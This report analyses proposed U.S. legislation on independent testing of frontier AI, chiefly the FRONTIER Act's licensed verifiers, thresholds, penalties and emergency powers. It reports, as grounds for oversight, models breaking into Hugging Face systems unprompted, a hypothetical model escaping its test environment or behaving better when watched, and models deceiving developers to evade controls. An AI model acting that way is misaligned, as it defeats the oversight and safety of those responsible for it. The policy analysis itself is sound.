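# Independent testing of advanced AI models in the 2027 Democratic congressional agenda

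## What Democrats announced in November 2026 and what independent testing means

Independent testing of an AI model means that someone other than its developer examines the model or the developer's safety practices. No U.S. federal statute requires it. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models and decide how much to publish. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a DeepLearning.AI news item from May 2026, reported that the government sees some models before release, but only because the companies agreed to show them. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, and within days they were talking about requiring independent testing.

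### The Reuters report of November 6

The plan became public in a Reuters story by Courtney Rozen, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Rozen wrote that once the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats intend to introduce bills that would shield consumers from electricity costs tied to data centers, require independent testing of advanced AI systems, and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm their products cause. Rozen attributed this to "lawmakers, congressional aides and advocates", not all of whom have a vote in Congress.

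Only one office gave details on testing. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, one of the party's leading voices on AI policy, plans to push legislation under which independent experts would evaluate leading AI models against safety standards, according to Francis Grubar, Trahan's deputy chief of staff. Grubar said Trahan would also pursue legislation on liability. Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which dates from July, already proposed testing by government-licensed private auditors.

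Other Democrats in the Reuters story wanted different things. Zoe Lofgren of California, who is seeking to chair the House Science Committee, called for "responsible regulations" that would also foster innovation, but Reuters does not report Lofgren proposing a testing requirement. In October, Lofgren and other Democratic committee leaders had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to detail their security practices and report cases in which AI tools took actions their designers did not intend. Abdul El-Sayed, who had just won a Senate seat in Michigan, had campaigned for an independent agency with the power to police AI developers. Reuters's description of the proposal does not specify whether the agency would test models itself, pay others to test them, or only handle paperwork.

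Rozen found only an intention to introduce bills, which any member of Congress can do. The story contains no vote count and no promise from a party leader to bring a testing requirement to the floor. Rozen wrote that any AI legislation faces steep odds while President Donald Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, is in the White House. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the financial firm Raymond James, thought the probability "much higher than people anticipate", partly because he thought a crisis could build the support that is now missing. Two weeks later, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set up guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press (2026) article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

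### What Chuck Schumer has and has not promised

Chuck Schumer of New York leads the Senate Democrats, and Reuters described him as the expected majority leader. The majority leader has the most control over which bills get a Senate vote. According to the November 6 story, Schumer said at an event in Washington the day before that protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centers would be among his priorities. The story includes nothing from him on testing, so it would be a mistake to attribute the testing plan to him.

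Schumer has raised the subject elsewhere, mostly to say that the Trump administration owes the Senate an explanation. In September he asked for a classified briefing for all senators, as the New York news site FingerLakes1.com reported in *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). Among other things, he wanted the briefing to cover the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, which he said it had not made public. He said Congress might need to act if the administration did not, but his announcement did not describe a bill.

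His earlier record is similar. In 2023 he convened nine forums on AI, then led a group of two Democrats and two Republicans who recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years. The money would have paid for new testing standards, among other things, according to SecurityWeek's *Senators Urge $32 Billion in Emergency Spending on AI*. Testing standards describe how to test a model but do not require companies to give testers access.

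Schumer's closest thing to a current commitment is a statement his spokesperson gave Newsweek in late November, reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). The spokesperson said Senate Democrats will make AI a top priority and are working on "comprehensive legislation" covering risks to national security, workers and consumers. Schumer has therefore committed himself to AI legislation and to moving early, but none of these statements commits him to compulsory outside testing, Trahan's bill or any competing bill.

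Several other Democratic senators have gone further. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is running against Schumer for the leadership, wants mandatory, independent evaluation of leading AI companies, Giella reports. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Schumer and Van Hollen on November 19 that the next leader should have a plan ready on day one, including policies that "support a robust third-party evaluation ecosystem" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). This is a softer request than Van Hollen's, since a government can give evaluators money and guidelines and still let companies turn them away. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had already published principles in October that look to a federal role in testing, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

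### The incidents and the polls behind the plan

*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that two years ago the public knew AI mainly as a research aid and image generator, whereas models now solve long, multistep problems on their own and have carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. OpenAI disclosed that during testing its models had broken into the systems and databases of Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models and data, without being instructed to. The breach did much to bring the issue to the Senate, and Democratic senators cited it in an August letter to the administration, described in the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*.

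Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York led four colleagues in writing a letter to the Trump administration about its oversight of AI models (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators first asked what process and standards the government uses to decide that a frontier model endangers national security (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also argued that rigorously evaluating such models "requires a statutory framework" (quoted in MeriTalk). They were asking for rules that companies and the public could read in advance, and had not yet said who should do the testing.

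Advocacy groups were blunter. In a letter of September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and many others wrote that audits of AI models must be mandatory and independent. They also asked for models to be examined before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The Hugging Face breach shows why examination before internal deployment matters. The breach happened during testing, before any customer was involved, so a law that required outside examination only just before public release could have brought the examiners in too late.

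Most Americans favor some kind of rules for AI. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91 percent think the country should establish safety guardrails for AI and that 74 percent do not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The distrust is more relevant to independent testing than general support for guardrails is, because it gives people a reason to want someone else to check the companies' work. It is less clear whether AI safety affected how people voted. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) points out that more than half of midterm voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice. However, that result combines worries about dangerous models with worries about electric bills.

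### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A statute needs a more precise definition, so that a company can tell in advance whether a model will be covered. The FRONTIER Act uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

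The count is easy to estimate. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training consists of feeding it text in small pieces called tokens and adjusting the parameters so that it predicts the next piece better. For each token, each parameter costs about two operations to make the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustment. That gives a rule of thumb for models that use all their parameters on every token:

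training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For example, a hypothetical developer, Tamarack, might train a model called Heron with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The training would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take 30,000 chips a little over three months if each sustained 400 trillion operations a second.

Legislators like this measure for practical reasons. Tamarack knows the figure when it plans the training run, long before anyone knows what Heron can do, and an outsider can check it against records of how many chips were used and for how long. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. Runs of this size are too expensive for universities and small firms, so the threshold doesn't affect them.

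But compute measures the resources used to train a model, while the danger comes from what the model can do. If Tamarack had stopped at 30 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9 × 10^25 operations, and the law would not have covered a model almost as capable as Heron. Each year, better training methods reduce the number of operations needed to reach the same capability. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers. They can improve a finished model's results by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training count. A threshold fixed in statute will therefore exempt increasingly capable models over time, unless someone has the authority to change it.

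### Evaluation, audit and verification

Politicians use different words for what the outsiders would do, sometimes for the same job. Trahan's office speaks of evaluating models, while Van Hollen, in Giella's account, wants to evaluate companies. The advocates' letter switches from "evaluations" to "auditing" within a paragraph. Tamarack can help distinguish these terms.

Suppose Tamarack has a safety framework, a written set of rules for finding and reducing severe risks from its models. The company promises in the framework that no employee will put a new model to work before Tamarack has tested the model's hacking ability, and that it will not sell any model that solves more than 50 of a set of 100 hacking tasks. Tamarack announces that Heron solved 31 and puts it on sale.

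Evaluation means giving the model tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. An outside evaluator gives Heron better tools and more time than Tamarack did, and Heron solves 58. In two runs it also tries to break into a computer outside the exercise. Nobody could have learned this from Tamarack's files. A more skillful evaluator, though, might get Heron to solve 75. Heron may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. And an evaluator with access only to the model cannot know what Tamarack's staff have been doing with it.

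That requires an audit, which checks the developer's records and conduct against its written commitments or the law. The auditor reads logs and interviews engineers, and finds that they used Heron to write company software for six weeks before anyone ran the hacking tests, which broke Tamarack's first promise. But the auditor may never have used Heron, and can hold the company only to rules that exist. If Tamarack's framework doesn't cover biological weapons, the company could pass its audit while selling a model that gives expert help in making one.

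Verification, in the narrow sense, means confirming a particular claim, here that Heron solved 31 of 100 tasks. The verifier repeats Tamarack's test under Tamarack's conditions and also gets 31. The verifier then compares the file that was tested with the file that customers use and finds that they differ, because Tamarack tested an early version and sold a later one. Without that comparison, the verifier would have confirmed a correct score for a model that customers don't use. Even if the files had matched, the verifier would have had no reason to ask whether Tamarack's conditions were too easy on the company. The evaluator arrived at 58 by asking that question.

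The legislation does not follow these definitions. The FRONTIER Act calls its licensed private assessors "independent verification organizations", but assessing a developer can require all of the work that the Tamarack example divides up. The access a bill gives outside assessors, whether to the model, the company's records, or both, is a better guide to their work than the bill's title.

Most of the proposals involve two federal bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US standards agency and part of the Commerce Department. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates advanced AI models. Garance Burke's November story for the Associated Press, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), uses a newer name for the center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

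With the vocabulary settled, one can put the same four questions to every proposal:

1. Who tests? Tamarack might choose and pay its own examiner, or the government might pick one or send its own staff.
2. Which models? The answer depends on where the line falls, and on whether the law reaches Heron during the six weeks when only employees were using it.
3. Against what standard? The limit of 50 tasks was Tamarack's own. A legislature or an agency could set a different one, or none.
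4. With what consequence? Heron scored 58. Tamarack might have to publish that number, pay a fine, or take the model off the market, and under some laws it might have to do nothing at all.

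## The FRONTIER Act of July 2026: private auditors licensed by the government

Under the FRONTIER Act, federally licensed private organizations would check the work of the largest AI companies. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill with two more members of each party on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill, H.R. 9925, was referred that day to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

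### From a 269-page draft to a bill in seven weeks

Most of the bill comes from the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June for comment before introducing a bill. The draft also covered job training, cybersecurity and research. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Much of the criticism concerned how the draft would displace state laws, and the sponsors then narrowed that part.

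The sponsors also rebuilt the testing provisions. The June draft had CAISI license the private verifiers and required every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire one for a combined audit and assessment. The July bill splits that work into two checks for companies of different sizes and gives the licensing to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the draft. The Secretary of Commerce gains the power to suspend a model in an emergency. The sponsors dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers and its $100 million a year for CAISI, a sum given in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. They also removed a clause that would have ended the testing regime after three years.

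The revision won over some critics of the June draft, including Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but still "net-negative as written" because of its effect on state laws. Weeks later, in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements that Trahan published, he called the revised bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" but did not endorse the bill.

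### Which companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) or reinforcement learning (training by reward). A developer like Tamarack would therefore still exceed the threshold if it stopped its first run at 9 × 10^25 operations and then used 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning.

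A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, such a model. Its other duties depend on its revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
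| Large frontier developer | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of the risks of internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

OpenAI almost certainly qualifies for the top tier. The Next Web reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That revenue is twice what the top tier requires over three years. The figures imply costs of about $21 billion for the quarter. Some of that paid for running models for customers, which the bill does not count as development, but it is hard to see how three years of development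 could have cost less than $10 billion. Anthropic almost certainly qualifies too. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the two companies' combined annualized revenue at $100 billion in July. Even if Anthropic's share were only a fifth, it would earn $5 billion every three months. Google and Meta pass the revenue test on advertising alone, since the bill counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI.

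Daniel Parshall, director of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, estimates in *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) that the top tier holds "roughly five companies", but he does not name them. A reasonable guess is the five that House Democrats questioned about security in October: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX. Supporters see the small number as an advantage. In Trahan's collection, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for concentrating on a handful of companies and leaving everyone else alone.

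Size is a poor measure of danger in one respect, because a company must meet both money tests before the audit and IVO requirements apply. Parshall's example of a lab with plenty of capital and no revenue is Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which was worth $32 billion when Parshall last checked. Under the June draft, such a lab had no obligations. The July bill would require it to publish reports on any frontier model it released and to disclose incidents, but it could spend $12 billion on training and still not need an audit or an IVO. Daniel King, Hammond's colleague at the foundation and a supporter of the bill, wants Congress to close this gap by applying the requirements to companies that meet either test.

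The definition of a frontier developer is unclear for start-ups that build on other companies' models. Suppose Tamarack publishes the parameters of its model Heron, and a start-up called Alder trains Heron further on legal documents, adding 10^23 operations to the original 1.2 × 10^26. Alder's version is a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But Alder may not be a frontier developer, because the definition covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using" more than the threshold amount of compute, and Alder used only a thousandth of that amount. If regulators add the two runs together, Alder must publish a report with each new version and disclose incidents, though it is far too small to need an audit. If they count only Alder's own compute, it has neither duty. That narrower reading would also let two companies avoid the rules by splitting a training run.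 If one trained a model to 9 × 10^25 operations and the other added 2 × 10^25, neither would be a frontier developer, even though the finished model exceeds the threshold.

Foreign companies get no exemption. The bill covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, would have to file reports if it trained a model above the threshold and sold access to Americans. The upper tiers are harder to apply to foreign companies because development spending counts only if the company incurs it in interstate or foreign commerce. In American law, "foreign commerce" usually means commerce between the United States and another country, so Moonshot could argue that salaries in Beijing don't count. It would also be difficult to collect a fine from a company with no American assets, and the government could not retrieve the parameters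 of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

The Under Secretary must review all of these thresholds at least every two years and may raise them but not lower them. This restriction fits poorly with the bill's own criteria, under which the Under Secretary is to set each threshold at the level that best captures the developers who present catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Such advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. King and Parshall both want the Under Secretary to be able to lower the thresholds as well. King would also let a model qualify by scoring high enough on benchmarks that the Commerce Department chooses, which would tie coverage to what the model can do.

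### The compliance audit and the IVO's assessment

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. Once a year it must hire an outside auditor to check that it did. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience with experts in frontier model safety, but does not need a license. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted records and interview staff, but the company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

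This kind of audit would catch Tamarack's premature use of Heron but miss the gap on biological weapons, unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks covered that point. King compares the audit to a professor quickly checking that a student's essay answers the question, before judging whether the argument is sound.

Very large developers must retain an IVO in addition to having the yearly audit. The IVO assesses whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations are good enough. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* says that no American law currently requires them to be good enough, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. An audit that only checks compliance would do little about that, because a company can pass it by promising less.

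The assessment covers internal use as well as public release. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Trahan's collection, sees this as a main attraction because federal third-party evaluation would give the government insight into what the labs do with their models in-house. The company must give the IVO timely access to unredacted materials, staff, systems and anything else the IVO reasonably needs. The company may impose security rules narrowly tailored to protecting its secrets, and the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best existing outside assessments of AI companies lack features that other industries treat as standard, above all extensive use of non-public information. The bill would give IVOs more access than outside assessors can now demand.

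### Who may become an IVO, and who hires it

King traces the idea of licensed private regulators to an April 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which the government sets the goals and the regulators compete to meet them. The idea's main advocate in Washington is the nonprofit Fathom. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version in which AI companies choose whether to take part, and those that do earn a mark of trust and some legal clarity. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to take part.

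A license applicant must send the Under Secretary a plan that covers the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would keep them current, how it would prescribe corrections and check that the company made them, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary may grant the license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on particular risks. An IVO may subcontract specialized work, such as testing a model's knowledge of pathogens, but remains responsible for the result.

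The Under Secretary must revoke the license of an IVO that loses its independence, seriously departs from its plan or lets its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its license if a model it verified turns out not to meet the standard. The June draft made no exceptions to this last rule, but the July bill exempts an IVO that reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company then ignored.

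The most disputed feature is that the company hires its own IVO. The bill uses the word "retain", which King reads as letting the company hire an IVO "of its choice". The sponsors returned to this point in their November revision. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this creates a conflict of interest. A verifier that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for a lenient one. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. But it explicitly bans tying fees to results only in the provision on yearly audits, so for IVOs that protection would have to come from the rules.

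King thinks competition will help, because no developer wants an IVO that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That gives IVOs a reason to be quick, capable and inexpensive, but not to be strict. Strictness depends on King's other incentive, the threat of losing the license, which requires a vigilant Under Secretary. Fathom quotes its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, who similarly relies on verifiers being "accountable for real-world outcomes". The clearest such outcome is a catastrophe, and revoking the license afterward would do little to remedy the harm.

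The small number of customers makes it harder for verifiers to stay independent. If only five companies must retain an IVO, a verifier with one client may get nearly all of its income from that client, and five clients cannot support many verifiers. The sponsors seem aware of the danger and would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they are really independent.

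Lawsuits would not do much to discipline IVOs either. If a model that an IVO assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. One practical argument for this immunity is that few organizations would take on the work if a single mistake could expose them to claims for a billion dollars. The Institute for Law & AI's article instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the danger, whereas the worst penalty for a careless IVO would be the loss of its license.

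A Fortune (2026) commentary supporting the bill argues that inspectors, auditors and insurers grew up around every important earlier technology, and that a legal requirement would create the same profession for AI by guaranteeing it customers. That seems right about demand, but there is no guarantee that enough skilled people will leave the AI companies to join the profession.

### What follows from a bad report

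The IVO must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company cannot soften the text before the government reads it. Suppose Tamarack has grown into the top tier, and its IVO finds that Heron's safeguards against hacking are too weak. Tamarack has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the IVO's recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, Tamarack must send the government its response and the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If new information undermines the IVO's conclusions, the IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days of realizing it.

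This procedure doesn't expressly require Tamarack to fix the safeguards. The penalties are for violations such as failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, or misleading the government in the response. A company that files on time and admits that it will leave a weakness in place has arguably broken no rule. The Under Secretary could change this, since the licensing rules must include "provisions regarding circumstances mandating corrective action", but the bill doesn't specify those circumstances. Fathom strongly supports the bill but names this as its priority for improvement. It wants the government to be able to press companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is close.

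Even the existing penalties are small relative to the largest companies' revenue. The maximum is $1 million per violation per day. If OpenAI shut its IVO out of a building for 90 days, it would owe at most $90 million, or 0.9 percent of the $10 billion it took in during the third quarter. Five simultaneous violations over the same period would cost at most $450 million, or 4.5 percent. The same $90 million would be ruinous for a company at the bottom of the large tier, which may have earned little more than $50 million in three years. For the biggest companies, the injunction matters more, because the Attorney General can ask a court to order compliance and a company that defies the order risks contempt.

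The act's strongest power lets the Secretary of Commerce, after a referral from an IVO, suspend or restrict a model's development, release, or use inside the company. An IVO must make this referral, which is separate from its ordinary reports, within 72 hours of determining that a model falls short of the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The company can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, but it cannot go to court until the order is final, except to bring constitutional claims. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a fresh finding. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully breaks an order faces up to ten years in prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model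 on these grounds.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk already concerns what might happen, so any such risk that a model carries today could count as "present". On that reading, the word "imminent" adds almost nothing and the Secretary's power is very wide. A court would probably look for something more urgent, but the sponsors would do better to clarify the definition in the bill.

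The Secretary can issue an emergency order against any frontier developer, but as Parshall points out, only IVOs have a duty to raise the alarm, and only the top tier of developers has IVOs. A smaller developer whose model escaped its test environment would probably have to report a "loss of control" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. The Under Secretary would have no duty to pass the report on and no power to subpoena documents. The lack of subpoena power matters less for very large companies, because the Under Secretary can obtain the IVO's unredacted files and order an extra assessment at any time.

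### Does the bill require testing?

On the day the bill was introduced, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of its Republican sponsors, pointed to the Hugging Face breach. The FRONTIER Act does not quite require the natural response to such an event, which is to have someone else test the model. It defines an assessment as a review of whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation of detected risks are adequate. It does not prescribe hacking or biology tests, or set the number of hours that an outsider must spend with the model. It also does not require an IVO to examine a new model before release, so Tamarack could finish Heron a week after one assessment report and sell it for months before the next.

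The act could lead to testing in several ways. An IVO's plan must include benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary must find them adequate to ensure that "frontier models assessed by the IVO" meet the standard. The right of access extends to systems, so an IVO could ask to run Heron. A large developer's framework must explain how it uses third parties to assess whether a model will exceed its risk thresholds. An IVO also has a strong reason not to rely on paperwork, because its license is revoked when models it verified fall short.

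A competent IVO would very likely try to defeat Tamarack's safeguards before judging them. But a lazy or friendly IVO could accept Tamarack's own score of 31 on the hacking tasks, review the procedure that produced it, and declare the procedure sound. The bill would prevent this only if the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments ruled it out.

The sponsors have a good reason for leaving the tests open. King argues that technical standards written into a statute would soon be obsolete, and Fathom makes the same case for letting verifiers improve their methods. That is a reason to let experts choose the tests, but Congress could still require an outsider to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release. As introduced, the bill guarantees that an outsider will examine the company but makes it only likely that one will examine the model.

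In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom's staff who supported the June draft complained that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose, and that the science of measuring AI falls far short of what serious oversight needs. An IVO with full access would reduce the reliance on disclosure, but it would still have to work with the same immature science.

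### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Whatever methods an IVO uses, it must finally decide whether the company has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls this the benchmark for IVO assessment. It means mitigation good enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. In its simplest form, the company passes if

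expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm if it happens

Suppose Heron brings $40 billion of benefits a year and, with its current safeguards, has a one in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. If each death is valued at $10 million, the epidemic would do $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is then $10 billion a year, and Heron passes easily. If the IVO puts the chance at one in 200 instead, the expected harm is $50 billion a year and Heron fails. No test can distinguish one in 1,000 from one in 200 for an event that has never happened, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

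Under this formula, if Heron became twice as useful, Tamarack could double the risk of an epidemic and still pass. The bill also compares total benefits with total risk, without testing whether one more precaution would be worth its cost. A $5 million filter that halved the chance of an epidemic from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 would prevent $5 billion a year in expected harm, but Tamarack would pass without it. In negligence cases, American courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented, and under that approach Tamarack would have to buy the filter.

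The definition also leaves unclear whose benefits count and whose anticipation matters. It does not distinguish benefits to the public from Tamarack's profits, and the people who die in an epidemic may never have used Heron.

ARI's president, Brad Carson, objects that the bill leaves companies to do this weighing themselves. He concedes that the government could halt a release, but in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* he warns against leaving the initial decision to labs with a strong incentive to release risky systems. His objection is only partly right for the largest companies. They do decide when to release a model, but the IVO applies the benchmark independently and can report that they got it wrong. The objection is stronger than he makes it for companies in the two lower tiers, because no outsider applies the benchmark to them. For example,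 a lab with $4 billion in revenue and $30 billion in development spending needs only a compliance audit.

In the benchmark's defense, any standard for a rare disaster has to tolerate some risk or forbid the technology. Congress could set a fixed ceiling, such as one chance in a million per year, and a popular model would then be allowed no more risk than any other. But showing that Heron was under the ceiling would be just as hard for an IVO. The best argument for the bill's version is that it forces someone outside the company to send the government a signed, written opinion on the question.

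### If Congress enacted the bill on July 1, 2027

H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If the July 2026 text became law on July 1, 2027, the emergency power would take effect immediately. The Under Secretary would have 180 days, until December 28, 2027, to issue rules on safety frameworks, IVO licensing, and which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties. Companies already in the large tier would have until July 1, 2028, to publish their frameworks and hire their first compliance auditors.

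The duty to retain an IVO would come later, up to a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that has room for a client. If that happened on the day the rules came out, the largest companies would have until December 28, 2028, and the first regular report could arrive as late as June 2029. If the first license took another six months, until June 28, 2028, the hiring deadline would be June 28, 2029, and the first report might not arrive until late December of that year. Carson says the market for verifiers "will take years to set up", and these dates give that claim some support even if everyone meets every deadline. The more ambitious June draft would have required large developers to retain an IVO within a year of enactment, whether or not any licensed IVO had room for them.

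The Under Secretary may well miss the deadlines. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the post exists only because of one line in the bill's definitions, which has the Secretary of Commerce appoint the holder. The other under secretaries of commerce need Senate confirmation. The bill also authorizes no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire technical experts at higher pay, while the June draft would have given CAISI both. The new official would have to find staff and write three sets of rules in six months, in a field where the people best qualified to write them can earn far more at the companies they would regulate. The bill sets no date by which the Under Secretary must license anyone, and if no applicant qualified, the largest companies would never have to retain an IVO.

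## The November 2026 revision of the FRONTIER Act: who picks the evaluator

On November 19, 2026, weeks after the election, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised that the full text would follow, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service. The update still relies on federally licensed private verifiers. The July bill left each of the largest companies to hire its own verifier, but the revision gives the government ways to assign one.

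In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) attributed the update partly to the change in Congress. She wrote that requirements like those in the July bill "once felt like the best we could hope for" under Republican control and are now "table stakes". She also cited months of feedback and the threat of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

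### Stronger powers for evaluators and for the government

The July bill already let a verifier demand unredacted records, interviews and access to systems. Trahan now wants evaluators to have "embedded access" to the largest labs, which suggests a continuing presence inside the company. Tamarack's engineers used Heron for six weeks before anyone ran the hacking tests. An embedded evaluator might notice this in the first week, while one who visits twice a year would learn of it from the logs long afterward. Embedding matters most for recursive self-improvement, because when a model helps write its successor, the work happens inside the company, perhaps with no public release to prompt a review.

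Evaluators would also have to recommend corrections when they find a weakness. The July bill left this to the plan that each verifier submits for its license. Requiring it prevents a verifier from listing a problem and leaving the company to decide what, if anything, would solve it. But if the verifier tells Tamarack to install a particular filter, it will have to judge its own advice in its next report, a difficulty familiar to accountants.

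The recommendations would matter more because the government could order a company to make specific corrections. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce could intervene only against an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to suspend or restrict the model before requiring a correction as a condition for lifting the emergency order. Under the revision, Trahan wrote, the government could order corrections or pause a model whenever a developer "fails to adequately mitigate catastrophic risk". An official who hesitates to shut down a product with millions of users may be willing to order a better filter. The change largely answers Fathom's main criticism of the July bill.

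Incident reporting would widen too. The U.S. House of Representatives text from July covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to a model's parameters, or their alteration or theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model
- a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The revision adds near misses to the incidents that must be reported. If Heron tried to break out of its test environment and a firewall stopped it, Tamarack would probably have had nothing to report under the July version, because it never lost control of Heron. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they show where the next disaster might come from. Aviation has relied on reports of near misses since 1976, when NASA began collecting them confidentially from pilots and air traffic controllers.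 The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for honest mistakes that people report promptly.

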